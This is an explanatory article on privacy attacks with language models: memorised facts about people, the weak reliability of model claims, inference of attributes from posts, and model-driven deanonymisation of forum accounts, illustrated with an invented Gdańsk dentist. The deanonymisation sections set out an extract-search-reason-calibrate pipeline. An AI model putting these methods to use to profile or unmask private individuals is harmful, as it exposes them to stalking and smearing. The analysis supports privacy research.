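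A model that has retained nothing about a person usually still produces an answer. When Staufer and Morehouse tested eight models on 100 invented names, several repeatedly gave "ambidextrous" for handedness and "+1", the North American dialling code, for phone numbers. Answers were generally more consistent for famous people than for invented ones, so an attacker can treat inconsistency as a sign that the model has retained nothing. But this test is much weaker than eccentricity was in the Netflix attack, because a model can repeat the same default every time. When the models named websites on which famous people had accounts, the answers were fairly consistent, but only about 2 percent were right.

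Wang and Song found the same problem in newer models in October 2026. They asked three models whether each name belonged to a particular real person and instructed them not to guess. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still answered yes for 5 percent of the unrelated control names, Gemini 3.8 Flash for 20 percent and GPT-5.6 Luna for 15 percent. None of the control names belonged to anyone notable.

### People who are mentioned often

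Models retain something like a record of famous people. The three models Wang and Song tested identified between 93 and 99 percent of 995 widely viewed public figures as real people, and gave the right occupation for more than nine in ten of those. In Staufer and Morehouse's tests, GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave celebrities' full dates of birth with a precision of at least 0.83, which guessing cannot explain. The larger models often exceeded 0.8 on religion, party membership and sexual orientation, and Grok-3 reached 0.71 on the names of celebrities' mothers.

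Wang and Song also show, with a proper control, that a model's statement about a person can come from memory rather than from the text. They wrote short texts about, for example, someone who likes long walks and keeps a vegetable garden, inserted either a celebrity's name or a control name, and had the models label the person's occupation from the text alone. The correct label was "cannot determine". GPT-5.6 Luna gave the celebrity's real occupation in 17 percent of cases when the text used the celebrity's name, and in none when it used an unrelated control name. The rate was 31 percent for people who had attracted attention steadily over the year and 7 percent for those known for a single month's news, so lasting coverage seems to matter more than brief coverage. Of the 359 occupations, ages and countries that the model added for celebrities, 354 were true.

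The other two models added none of these details, though they had identified nearly all of the same people when asked directly. An attacker therefore cannot infer that a model has retained nothing about a person just because it adds no details. Hartmann and colleagues make the same point about memorisation research in general, since researchers can count only what known methods extract. When the text stated a different occupation, none of the three models replaced it with the real one. A model can therefore repeat a false fact from an attacker's prompt even when it has retained the true one.

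Most of what models retain about celebrities is in an encyclopedia, so an attacker gains little by asking. An attacker may gain more from information that was public during training and has since become hard to find. Staufer reports that Google receives about 47,000 requests a month under European law to remove pages from its results, 84 percent of them from private individuals. A search engine can comply by removing a link, but that leaves a model's parameters unchanged, so the model could still repeat a story that many sites copied before it was removed.

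## Checking a model's statement against public data

An attacker who asks a chatbot about Agnieszka Torwid, the invented dentist from Gdańsk, cannot realistically ask her whether the answer is true. Narayanan and Shmatikov likewise had no "oracle" to confirm their two IMDb matches. The attacker has to compare the chatbot's answer with another source, such as a news story, a public register or a second model's answer. The fourth assumption of record linkage, that the attacker can notice a false match, holds only if a false answer would change the result of that comparison.

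### Posing the question, ruling out answers and confirming one

An attacker can use outside facts to write the prompt, to rule out answers or to confirm the answer that remains. Torwid's name, profession and city go into the prompt to identify her. If the model then describes her as a dentist in Gdańsk, it may only be repeating the prompt, so the attacker needs facts that were not in the prompt to confirm its answer.

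The attacker can get round this by leaving a known fact out of the prompt, such as that Torwid studied in Lublin. A model that had retained text about her might name Lublin 80 percent of the time, while a model that was guessing might name it 4 percent of the time, because most dentists in Gdańsk studied locally. The answer "Lublin" is then 20 times as likely from a model that has retained text about her. If she had studied in Gdańsk, a guess might be right 60 percent of the time, and the factor would be only 1.3. An unusual fact is more useful here for the same reason that an obscure film was more useful in the Netflix attack.

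Even if the model passes this test, the attacker learns little about Torwid's health. Once Sweeney had found Weld's row in the hospital file, every diagnosis in that row belonged to him. In a model's completion, however, "Lublin" may come from a memorised interview and "epilepsy", in the next sentence, from a guess, so the attacker has to confirm each statement separately.

Ruling out answers also works better with a file than with a model. Narayanan and Shmatikov suggested that an attacker could use the date when the target joined Netflix to discard candidate records. If the target is one of six patients in a file, discarding the other five leaves the right record. A question to a model has no fixed list of answers, so an attacker who discards "migraine" and "asthma" may get another false answer. Every remaining answer agrees with the fact used to discard the others, so the attacker can't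 count that agreement again as confirmation.

Public data cannot expose every false statement. Hartmann and colleagues distinguish two kinds of hallucination, meaning plausible content that a model produces without any basis. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the training data or the prompt, and an extrinsic one concerns something that neither covers. A public page may expose an intrinsic hallucination, but hardly any page states that a particular dentist does not have epilepsy, so public data will usually not contradict an invented diagnosis.

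### How much a second source adds

Suppose that 2 percent of people like Torwid have epilepsy. Suppose also that a model, when asked about each of them, generates a statement that the person has epilepsy for 60 percent of those who have it and 5 percent of those who do not. The table applies these figures to 100,000 people.

| Who asserts that the person has epilepsy | People who have it | People who do not | Probability that the claim is true |
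|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | 2,000 | 98,000 | 2% |
| The model | 1,200 | 4,900 | 20% |
| The model and an independent source of equal strength | 720 | 245 | 75% |
| The model and the web page from which it learned the claim | 1,200 | 4,900 | 20% |

The model's assertion that someone has epilepsy makes the condition ten times as likely as before, but the assertion is still wrong four times out of five because far more people do not have epilepsy. If a former colleague with the same error rates, but whose errors are unrelated to the model's, made the same claim, the probability would rise to 75 percent. The colleague would make the claim about 60 percent of the 1,200 people the model correctly identified and only 5 percent of the 4,900 it misidentified.

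The last row assumes that the model outputs a claim of epilepsy exactly when a certain kind of web page contains one. An attacker who finds the page has then found the reason for the model's answer, and the 4,900 false claims are also on the web. If the page is an interview in which Torwid describes her seizures, the claim is probably true, but the attacker should then rely on the interview alone and not multiply its strength as evidence by that of the model's answer.

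An outsider can rarely tell which row applies, because websites copy from each other and many developers do not publish their training data. Even a page that appeared after the model was trained may repeat an older page that was in the training data.

### Asking again, or asking another model

The easiest check is to ask the same question several times, but matching answers prove little because they come from the same parameters and share whatever bias produced the first one. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, which may answer "7" more than 60 percent of the time when asked for a random number between 1 and 10, although no number is more correct than another.

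In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) measured how often a repeated answer is wrong. In a graduate course, 53 participants asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models difficult science and mathematics questions, repeating each question 50 times. In 77 percent of the science cases, at least 80 percent of the full model's answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48 percent of those high-agreement cases. Participants wrote their own prompts, but for 28 percent of the questions everyone who tried the full model got a confident error, so rewording the question is not a reliable test either. Consistency was still somewhat informative, since it correlated positively with correctness in every comparison, and a smaller model that reasoned step by step was wrong in only 28 percent of its high-agreement cases. Newer models may do better, and none of these questions concerned private individuals.

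An answer can be true even if the model doesn't repeat it. *Who Gets Named* (2026) examined models that search the web before answering. When a model had named someone, the same prompt produced that name again in a median of only 5 percent of repeat calls.

A second model looks more like an independent witness, but it has probably learned from many of the same web pages. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the joint rate is

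*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If one model is wrong on 10 percent of false claims and another on 5 percent, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.5 percent of false claims. If the first model is also wrong on every claim the second gets wrong, both will be wrong on 5 percent, ten times as many, with the same individual error rates.

Across 15 models with downloadable weights, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.25 between the errors in pairs of models' text answers. When applied to Torwid, this correlation means that two models that each wrongly assert epilepsy 5 percent of the time will both do so about 1.4 percent of the time, up from 0.25 percent if their errors were independent. If the same correlation holds for people who have the condition, both models assert it for 42 percent of them, and the probability that their shared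 claim is true is about 37 percent. That is higher than the 20 percent from one model but about half of what a second, independent source would give.

Choosing models from different developers made little difference. Gorbett and colleagues also read the models' judgements from their internal activity. With one method, pairs from the same family jointly accepted 9.8 percent of false claims, and pairs from different families accepted 8.9 percent. With another method, the mixed pairs did slightly worse than the same-family pairs.

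Other studies found even closer agreement on errors. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of the questions correctly, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. Better models may not solve this problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to share more of their errors.

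An attacker can catch some shared errors without knowing the truth by asking about a claim and its opposite separately. If two models both accept "Torwid qualified before 2005" and "Torwid qualified in 2005 or later", both must be wrong about one of them. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, this check exposed between 30 and 78 percent of the false claims that both models accepted in their text answers. In the remaining cases, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so the check could not distinguish their answers from correct ones.

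### The gap between the best answer and the next

Narayanan and Shmatikov accepted a match only if the best record scored much higher than the second-best, a gap they called eccentricity. The second-best record in the Netflix file belonged to another real subscriber, so a large gap meant that nobody else in the file fitted the facts nearly as well. A model's top answer can also score far above the next, but that gap compares two answers about the same woman, such as "epilepsy" and "migraine". A model could put epilepsy far ahead for every dentist who takes a particular medicine, so a large gap doesn't show that the facts fit only her.

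The gap also depends on which answers the attacker compares, since omitting a strong alternative widens it. Narayanan and Shmatikov could test the method by deleting records from the file, but an outsider cannot delete Torwid from the model. The gap regains some of its meaning if the model must choose among a fixed set of real profiles.

Staufer and Morehouse calculated a confidence score of this kind, which is high when one of up to 20 candidate answers dominates the others. Several models had moderate scores, between 0.45 and 0.70, for answers about celebrities' medical conditions, net worth and step-parents, but often fewer than one in five of those answers were right.

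### False statements that a search may seem to support

A quick search can mislead an attacker even when the correct information is public. In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, complained that ChatGPT had described him as having gone to prison over a bribery scandal that he had exposed. 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese review of five such disputes, reports that he did not sue. A search for Hood's name and the word "bribery" would find genuine stories about the scandal. An attacker who only checked that both terms appeared on the same page would take these stories as confirmation, although they identify Hood as the person who exposed the scandal.

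When a model cites a source, checking its statement still requires opening that source. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes a complaint by James Keene, an author and television producer. Keene alleges that one of Google's AI-written search summaries cited Wikipedia for the statement that he was serving a life sentence, even though the Wikipedia article did not contain it. A court has not yet decided whether the allegation is true.

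Checking works well when someone has the relevant document and reads it. In another dispute covered by 報新聞, ChatGPT summarised a legal complaint for a journalist and wrongly stated that the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The journalist did not believe it, which was one reason a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that three popular models all gave the wrong title and year when asked for the title of the computer scientist Adam Kalai's dissertation. Anyone with access to the dissertation could have spotted the errors, but no library holds Torwid's medical history for a reader to check a model's statement against.

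An attacker also cannot rely on false answers to look like confusion with somebody famous. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on 2,925 questions about scientists. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61 percent of all questions, but in only 45 to 57 percent of those the models got wrong. Errors were also less common when one of the candidates was very famous. The error rate fell from 10.9 to 5.1 percent for the GPT model at its high setting, and from 38.4 to 27.8 percent for the DeepSeek model at its low setting.

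### Searching the web for a model's exact words

Researchers can confirm memorisation more reliably by searching a large collection of web text for a long completion, since a model could not reproduce a whole paragraph by chance. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 texts with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, selected 1,800 that seemed likely to be memorised and searched the web for them. With OpenAI's help, they also checked these texts against the training data, and confirmed that 604 were memorised. Some contained people's names, addresses or phone numbers.

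Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues extended the method in 2023 to ChatGPT, whose training data OpenAI had not published. They combined several public collections into about nine terabytes of web text and searched it for exact copies of passages from ChatGPT's output that were at least 50 tokens long (tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes). They spent about 200 dollars on queries and obtained more than 10,000 different memorised passages. The collection was only a partial substitute for the training data, so a passage missing from it could still have been memorised.

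When a model's training data are public, researchers can start from the original document. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) selected 483 email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses and gave models the text that preceded each one. A model with 6.9 billion parameters reproduced 13.6 percent of them exactly, and one with 160 million parameters reproduced 2.7 percent. Some of these may have been guessable from the preceding text, as many of the email addresses in Luo and colleagues' study were.

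These checks can show a researcher whether the model copied a passage, but an attacker needs to know whether the passage is true, and a model can reproduce a false rumour word for word. A match also requires a public copy, so the method confirms only what was already on the web. If the attacker finds a page about Torwid's epilepsy, anyone else could have read it, and the model's output only helped the attacker decide what to search for. If the attacker finds nothing, the statement may be invented, or it may come from a private document or a page that no longer exists. The check can't confirm facts that are not public, which are the ones an attacker has most to gain from.

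### Whether gathering public facts can do harm

A public fact can still harm someone when it appears in a new place. Hartmann and colleagues note that taking public information about people out of its context can count as a privacy risk, even if a model was trained only on public data. A running club's results, a school newsletter and a photograph of a street may each be harmless, but together they could let a violent former partner work out where a woman lives and when she is out. European law can also protect facts about people after they are published. Staufer argues that a fact a model has learned about an identifiable person is personal data under the GDPR, the European data protection law, if others have a reasonably likely means of accessing it.

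The people in Staufer and Morehouse's study were less worried. They considered only 4 percent of GPT-4o's answers about them a violation of privacy, and 5 percent of the correct answers. However, few of them had tested a medical condition or a phone number. Seventy-two percent said they would want language models to erase or correct personal data about them.

The reply is right about the harm, but it describes a different attack from linkage to an unknown record. The attacker collects facts available elsewhere, and could find some of them with an ordinary search engine. Deleted pages are an exception. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-2 had memorised text that website owners had since removed, and they identified it from copies Google had kept.

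A false statement can do harm even if no one confirms it. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over a false statement in a search summary that the state's attorney general had sued the company. It put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million, but no court has yet ruled on the claim. *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Google also failed to end a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over statements its AI made about him. Someone who wants to smear or blackmail a person may not care whether a model's statement is true, as long as other people believe it.

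## Inferring attributes from what a person has written

An attacker can paste Agnieszka Torwid's forum posts into a chatbot's prompt even if the chatbot has retained nothing about her. If the posts are really hers, a true record of her exists, and the first assumption of record linkage holds. The second assumption is that the attacker has facts from another source that overlap with the record. Sweeney had to buy a voter list containing Weld's name to get such facts, whereas in text-based attribute inference the model supplies them from its general knowledge about places, jobs and habits.

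### What the text contains and what the model adds

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Reddit user who complains about an intersection on the way to work: "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn". In a hook turn, drivers turn right from the left-hand side of the road. The comment names no city, but GPT-4 answered "Melbourne", where such turns are particularly common. An attacker could learn this about Melbourne's traffic without knowing anything about the writer.

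Suppose a forum has a million users, of whom 10,000 live in Melbourne. If one in 500 of the Melbourne users complains about a hook turn, and one in 500,000 of the others does, about 20 people in Melbourne and two elsewhere will write such a comment. An attacker who guesses that the writer of one of these comments lives in Melbourne will be right about 91 percent of the time. Besides the writer's comment, the attacker needs a rough idea of how many users live in Melbourne and how often people in different places mention hook turns.

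Staab and colleagues tested separately whether GPT-4 contains this kind of statistical knowledge. They took census data on 1,000 foreign-born residents of New York, gave the model a few facts about each, such as occupation and area, and had it guess another, such as income. GPT-4 did better than always guessing the most common value on all five attributes. For place of birth, income and sex, it almost matched programs trained on about 100,000 census records. Jayaraman and Evans's attacker could not impute ethnicity from only 50 known records, but an attacker with a general-purpose model may need no records of other people.

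Writers find it hard to tell which details reveal their personal attributes. In a test described in *Beyond PII* (2025), people read texts and tried to pick out the attributes that a model could infer from them. Between 21 and 67 percent of participants recognised each attribute, and only 8 percent identified all the attributes they should have. The revealing details may also be a small part of what someone has written. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) traced inferences about Reddit users' age and sex to a median of about 3 percent of their posts. Those posts alone were enough for a correct answer 52 percent of the time, compared with 7.5 percent for the same number of randomly chosen posts.

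### The study of 520 Reddit profiles

Staab and colleagues ran the first large study of attribute inference with general-purpose language models. They collected 5,814 comments that 520 Reddit users had written between 2012 and early 2016, and had nine models guess up to eight attributes of each user. GPT-4 did best, with its first guess matching the study's label in 85.5 percent of cases and one of its top three guesses matching in 95.2 percent. First guesses matched in 51 percent of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and 66 percent for the largest.

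Two people needed about 112 hours to label the profiles, which would cost roughly $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 processed them in 27.5 minutes for about $20. At that price, an attacker can profile everyone on a forum without a reason to suspect any of them.

The models were probably not recalling the comments from training. Staab and colleagues gave them the beginnings of 720 longer comments, and the models reproduced almost nothing except well-known jokes, links and similar material. The researchers could not run this check on the two Claude models.

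GPT-4's 85.5 percent is its score on only the attributes that a human labeller had found with reasonable certainty, 1,066 in all, or about two per profile. It matched about 911 of them, which is 22 percent of the 4,160 attributes in the full set (eight for each of 520 people). Nobody knows how well it would have done on the rest. The comments also came from 381 forums that the researchers chose because people there were likely to reveal personal details, such as forums for particular cities or for expectant parents. But the researchers limited each profile to about 3,000 tokens, and a real attacker might have far more text.

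Many of the attributes were easy to find. The labellers rated the difficulty of each one, and 26 percent of their original 1,184 labels were stated outright, as in "I am 19 years old". Another 47 percent followed directly from remarks such as a mention of "my wife". Only 8 percent were hard enough that the labellers could use a search engine, for instance to find out what a hook turn is. GPT-4 did well on the easier labels in this last group, which required looking something up more than reasoning. In a comparison limited to five attributes, it got 84 percent of these right, compared with 78 percent of the labels that required reasoning but no search. There were only 38 lookup cases, but the result fits the idea that the model's general knowledge replaces the search.

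An attacker who runs a chatbot can also steer the conversation to draw out more text. Staab and colleagues simulated this with GPT-4 playing both the chatbot and the users, and the chatbot's guesses about location, age and sex were right 59 percent of the time. Its guesses about sex were right 68 percent of the time, not far above the 50 percent expected from random guessing. Real people might reveal more or less than simulated ones.

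### Labels that were also guesses

The researchers labelled the Reddit users' attributes themselves, without having met the users. They inferred the attributes from the same comments, but also used forum names and search engines, which the models did not have. A match therefore shows that GPT-4 and a person reached the same conclusion. If both assumed that a man had written a comment about beard care, the study would count GPT-4's answer as correct even if the writer was a woman buying a present.

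A second labeller checked about a quarter of the data and agreed with 222 of 246 confident labels. This shows that the labels were consistent, but both labellers could have shared a wrong assumption. If 5 percent of the labels were false, GPT-4's true accuracy could range from 80.5 percent, if its answers matched every false label, to 90.5 percent, if it was right wherever the label was false.

Tests with independent labels suggest that language models can infer personal attributes from text. Staab and colleagues also gave GPT-4 tweets by 1,900 people from a 2018 competition, which had recorded each author's gender and included equal numbers of men and women. GPT-4 identified the author's gender correctly 90.2 percent of the time. The competition's winning program, trained specifically for the task, scored 82.2 percent on a similar set.

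Khan and colleagues checked inferred ages and sexes against those that 208 Reddit users had given in their flair, a short label next to a username. They filtered out comments that stated these facts directly. GPT-4o, prompted with a user's whole history, was still right 92.1 percent of the time, although an age range counted as correct if it contained the true age. Their own method, which links each inference to particular posts, scored 84.6 percent.

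### What a guess from base rates would score

Some attributes are much easier to guess than others. The table shows how often GPT-4's first guess matched the label in the Reddit study and how many answers it could choose from.

| Attribute | Labels | First guess matched | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% | 2 |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% | any place |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% | 4 |
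| Location | 232 | 86.2% | any place |
| Age | 120 | 78.3% | any age (within five years counted) |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% | any job |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% | 6 |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% | 5 |

The 95 percent accuracy with three guesses is less impressive than it looks, because more than a quarter of the labels are for sex, which has only two options, so three guesses always include the right one. Someone picking three answers at random would also be right 75 percent of the time on relationship status and 60 percent on income. Always guessing the most common values would do better, but Staab and colleagues report no such baseline for the Reddit profiles. The accuracy on location is stronger evidence, because no single city would be the right answer for more than a small share of users.

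In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) compared a model with base rates. They removed messages that explicitly stated age, gender or country from volunteers' chatbot histories, then had a model with downloadable weights infer all three from the remaining messages. They report weighted F1 scores. F1 combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1, and the weighted version averages the scores for the possible answers, weighting each by how common that answer is.

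Zaman and Garimella found that the model did much better than always guessing the most common answer would. The size of the gap can be estimated from a similar group, the 1,057 donors of ChatGPT histories in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026). Of these, 43.1 percent lived in India, 66 percent were men and 40.1 percent were aged 25 to 34. The last column shows the scores for always giving those three answers in that group.

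| Attribute | Model's F1 | F1 of the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.23 |

Good average accuracy can hide large errors. The model classified half of the women as men and gave the wrong country for about half of the Pakistani users, often placing them in America or Britain. It correctly classified nobody aged 45 or over. Only about 6 percent of the people in Zaman and Hoque's group were that old, so a model could misclassify all of them with little effect on its average accuracy. As Palley and Simonoff argued about statistical models, typical people are the most exposed to inference. Less typical people are more likely to be assigned a false attribute.

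Results are also weaker with short transcripts of speech. In *SPARC*, Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026) gave models about 200 words from one podcast speaker and a set of remarks by another, and asked whether the two were of the same sex. On recordings from different episodes, GPT-5-mini had an error rate of 38 percent, compared with 50 percent for chance. Judgments of whether two speakers belonged to the same age group were close to chance. Software had assigned most of the labels from the speakers' voices, and people who checked a sample agreed with its age labels only 64 percent of the time.

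### People judging inferences about themselves

The person an inference describes can usually say whether it is true. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) recruited 465 people in the United States to install PRIVA-SEE, an app that collected their calendar entries, contacts, current location and ten photos. Two Llama models drew inferences from this material, which included more than writing, and a further step selected the five that seemed most sensitive, specific and likely to be accurate. Each participant then rated five statements about themselves.

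Participants rated 48.8 percent of the statements accurate, 16.7 percent somewhat accurate, 13.1 percent somewhat inaccurate and 17.8 percent extremely inaccurate. Some of the accurate statements were very private. For instance, the system used a calendar entry celebrating two months on the medicine Concerta to infer that the calendar's owner had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

Wrong assumptions about income were the most common error, making up a third of those that participants explained. The system tended to infer that people who lived in a rich area were rich. This assumption may have failed unusually often because 29 percent of participants earned less than $25,000 a year, compared with 8 percent of the population. Another 19 percent of errors concerned timing, such as an activity the participant had given up. In 12 percent, the statement was true of somebody else. For example,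 the system inferred that one participant probably owned or rode a horse, but the person in the photo was the participant's daughter.

The study had no baseline for how often its statements would fit someone by chance, so it is hard to tell how much the accurate ones revealed. About 24 percent of all statements referred to "you or someone close to you", which makes them more likely to be true. Others, such as one describing a suburban homeowner with a moderate to high income, fit millions of people. Showing participants some statements drawn from a stranger's phone would have provided a baseline.

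Radway and colleagues compare their results with an earlier finding that data brokers were right about people's age group and gender only 24.4 percent of the time. But the brokers had to identify the same attributes for everyone, whereas PRIVA-SEE could select which attributes to infer for each person. Radway and colleagues are probably right that a large company could do better, since their study used older open models, only ten photos and about three minutes of computing per person.

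*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller study in which 18 people were shown inferences from their own ChatGPT histories. Participants rated 77 percent of 215 inferences accurate, though they had picked about half of the 215 because those stood out. Some errors came from text that was not about the participant. For example, one participant had pasted in a job advertisement, and the system treated a detail in it as a fact about them. An attacker who pastes Torwid's posts into a language model risks the same error whenever Torwid quotes someone else or describes a friend.

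### From inferred attributes to a person

A profile can correctly describe a dentist in Gdańsk without identifying her. Staab and colleagues suggest that an attacker could look up inferred attributes in public records such as voter lists, as Sweeney did. But Sweeney had exact birth dates and ZIP codes, while an age in the Reddit study counted as correct if it was within five years. In a city of 500,000 people, half of them women and their ages spread evenly over 80 years, about 34,000 women would match a profile's sex, city and age to that precision. An occupation shared by one person in 200 would reduce this to about 170, and a birthplace shared by one in 100 would reduce it to about two. These five attributes could therefore serve as quasi-identifiers, but only if all of them are correct.

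If each of five attributes has an 85 percent chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.85^5, or 44 percent. GPT-4's measured accuracies for sex, location, age, occupation and place of birth also multiply to 44 percent, and those for all eight attributes multiply to 17 percent. At the 48.8 percent accuracy in the smartphone study, five statements would all be right for about 3 percent of people.

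Attacks with the same average accuracy can distribute their errors differently across users. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defines the attacker's goal as maximizing the total number of correct attributes across all users. An attacker could reach 80 percent by getting all five attributes right for four users in five and none for the rest, or by getting four of five right for everyone. An exact join on all five would work for 80 percent of users in the first case and for nobody in the second. With 85 percent accuracy on each attribute, the share of users with all five right could be anywhere from 25 to 85 percent. It would be 44 percent if errors were independent, but is probably higher because errors tend to occur together. For example, a model that mistakes a 50-year-old for a student is likely to get her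 education and income wrong too.

An exact join fails whenever any attribute is wrong, but an attacker can also accept records that match on only some attributes. The table assumes independent errors, unrelated attributes, and a pool of 10,000 candidates that includes the target. It also assumes that, for each attribute, one person in ten has the value the model inferred.

| Attributes that must match | Chance that the target's record is accepted | Other people accepted, on average |
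|---|---|---|
| All 5 | 44% | 0.1 |
| At least 4 | 84% | 4.6 |
| At least 3 | 97% | 86 |

Allowing one mistake nearly doubles the chance of keeping the target but puts about five strangers on the list. Using the model's top three guesses for every attribute would work less well. If each set of three contained the true value 95 percent of the time, all five sets would contain it for 77 percent of targets, but about 24 strangers would also match. Allowing one mistake helps less when errors occur together, because a profile with one wrong attribute then often has several.

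Each inferred attribute must also add information that the others do not. If a model infers a high income only because someone lives in a rich area, it would infer the same for all the neighbours, so the income cannot help an attacker tell the target from them. If the inferred income is wrong, an exact join on it will reject the target's own record.

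## Matching anonymous profiles within a known pool

An attacker can have a language model compare two whole profiles and judge how much a mismatch matters, instead of joining records on separate attributes. Suppose an attacker has the professional profile of Agnieszka Torwid, the invented dentist in Gdańsk, and the posts of 89,000 accounts on a forum where nobody uses a real name. If one of those accounts is hers, the attacker has a candidate pool of real records, as Sweeney did. Success then depends on the third assumption of record linkage, that nobody else in the pool fits what the profile and the account have in common.

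Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, built such an attack, patterned on Narayanan and Shmatikov's. For each target, the attacker either names one candidate or declines to answer. The researchers used models mostly released in 2025 and did not publish their code.

### Extract, search, reason and calibrate

Unlike the Netflix file, forum posts do not consist of comparable facts, so the first stage, extraction, uses a language model to condense each person's posts into a short summary. Torwid's summary might be "dentist, lives on the Baltic coast, sails, has two daughters".

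The search stage then ranks the candidates. Narayanan and Shmatikov scored the films that two records had in common. Lermen and colleagues convert each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then look for the candidates whose embeddings are closest to the target's. A forum user who "straightens teeth for a living" can therefore rank high as a match for an orthodontist, although the two descriptions share no words.

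Embeddings take little enough compute to compare a target with everyone in a pool. In *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) instead use a model to narrow the pool. They randomly divide tens of thousands of candidate texts into groups, and the model picks the text in each group most likely to be by the target's author.

In the reasoning stage, a model reads the 15 or 100 best candidates beside the target's profile and picks one. The Netflix attack had no such stage and could only accept or reject the record with the highest score. In two of the three tests, a more capable model then checked the chosen pair. The paper illustrates how the model picks a candidate with invented film reviews. Two candidates rate a film within a point of the target's rating, but only one mentions the same actor in the same rooftop fight, so the model chooses that one.

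Calibration, like eccentricity, is used to decide whether the best match is good enough to accept. In two tests, the checking model gave each match a confidence score, and the attacker accepted matches above a threshold. In the third, a model compared pairs of proposed matches for different targets and judged which match in each pair was more plausible. Winners rose in the ranking and were then compared with other winners. Fifteen rounds of about 2,500 comparisons each were enough to sort the matches for 5,000 targets, whereas comparing every pair would have taken about 12.5 million comparisons. An attacker looking only for Torwid can't use this method, because it requires matches for many other targets to compare with hers.

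A model's stated confidence can help filter its answers, but the right threshold differs between models. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) had models with web access name the people behind invented interviews. For the six strongest configurations, keeping only high-confidence answers raised precision from 18–45 percent to 89–97 percent. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, answers marked "very high" were right 97 percent of the time, and those marked "high" only 44 percent.

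### Accounts whose owners are known

Testing the attack on truly anonymous accounts would expose people, and nobody could confirm the matches. Lermen and colleagues therefore created three sets of matching problems with known answers.

For the first, they found 987 people whose accounts on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A model removed names, web addresses and usernames from the Hacker News accounts and replaced the names of unique projects with general descriptions. It left in universities, interests and the names of colleagues. The attacker started from a LinkedIn profile and searched about 89,000 active Hacker News accounts for the one belonging to the same person.

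The second set came entirely from Reddit. It contained 9,781 people who had discussed films in 2024 both in Reddit's largest film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones, such as one for horror films. The researchers treated each person's posts in the large forum as one profile and those in the smaller forums as another. A model turned the posts into film reviews, each with a title, a date and a rating, which it usually estimated from the tone.

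For the third, they split each Reddit user's history in two and discarded a year of comments in between, so that the halves would not discuss the same events. The attacker had the earlier halves of 5,000 users' histories and searched for their matches in a pool of 10,000 later halves, 5,000 of which belonged to other people.

The table shows recall when the attacker sets the threshold to reach 90 or 99 percent precision. Every target had a match in the pool.

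| Profiles and method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| **LinkedIn to Hacker News** | | |
| Adapted Netflix algorithm | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search by embeddings | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search and reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |
| **Reddit film forums** | | |
| Adapted Netflix algorithm | not given | 0% |
| Search and reasoning | 8.5% | 2.8% |
| **Reddit histories cut in two** | | |
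| Adapted Netflix algorithm | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Search by embeddings | 38.3% | 16.0% |
| Search and reasoning | 47.8% | 20.3% |
| Search, reasoning and tournament | 67.3% | 38.4% |

The best result, 67.3 percent, appears as 68 percent in the paper's abstract.

The Netflix algorithm's near-zero scores are weak evidence of how well it works on the data it was designed for. For Hacker News, the researchers gave it a list of 332 attributes, such as programming languages and employers. For the divided histories, they gave it only the names of the forums where each person had posted. In the film test, both methods were supposed to start from the same titles, ratings and dates, but in the paper's example the model compares remarks about an actor and a scene, which the algorithm never received. The rise from 0.1 to 45.1 percent therefore reflects richer information as well as better matching.

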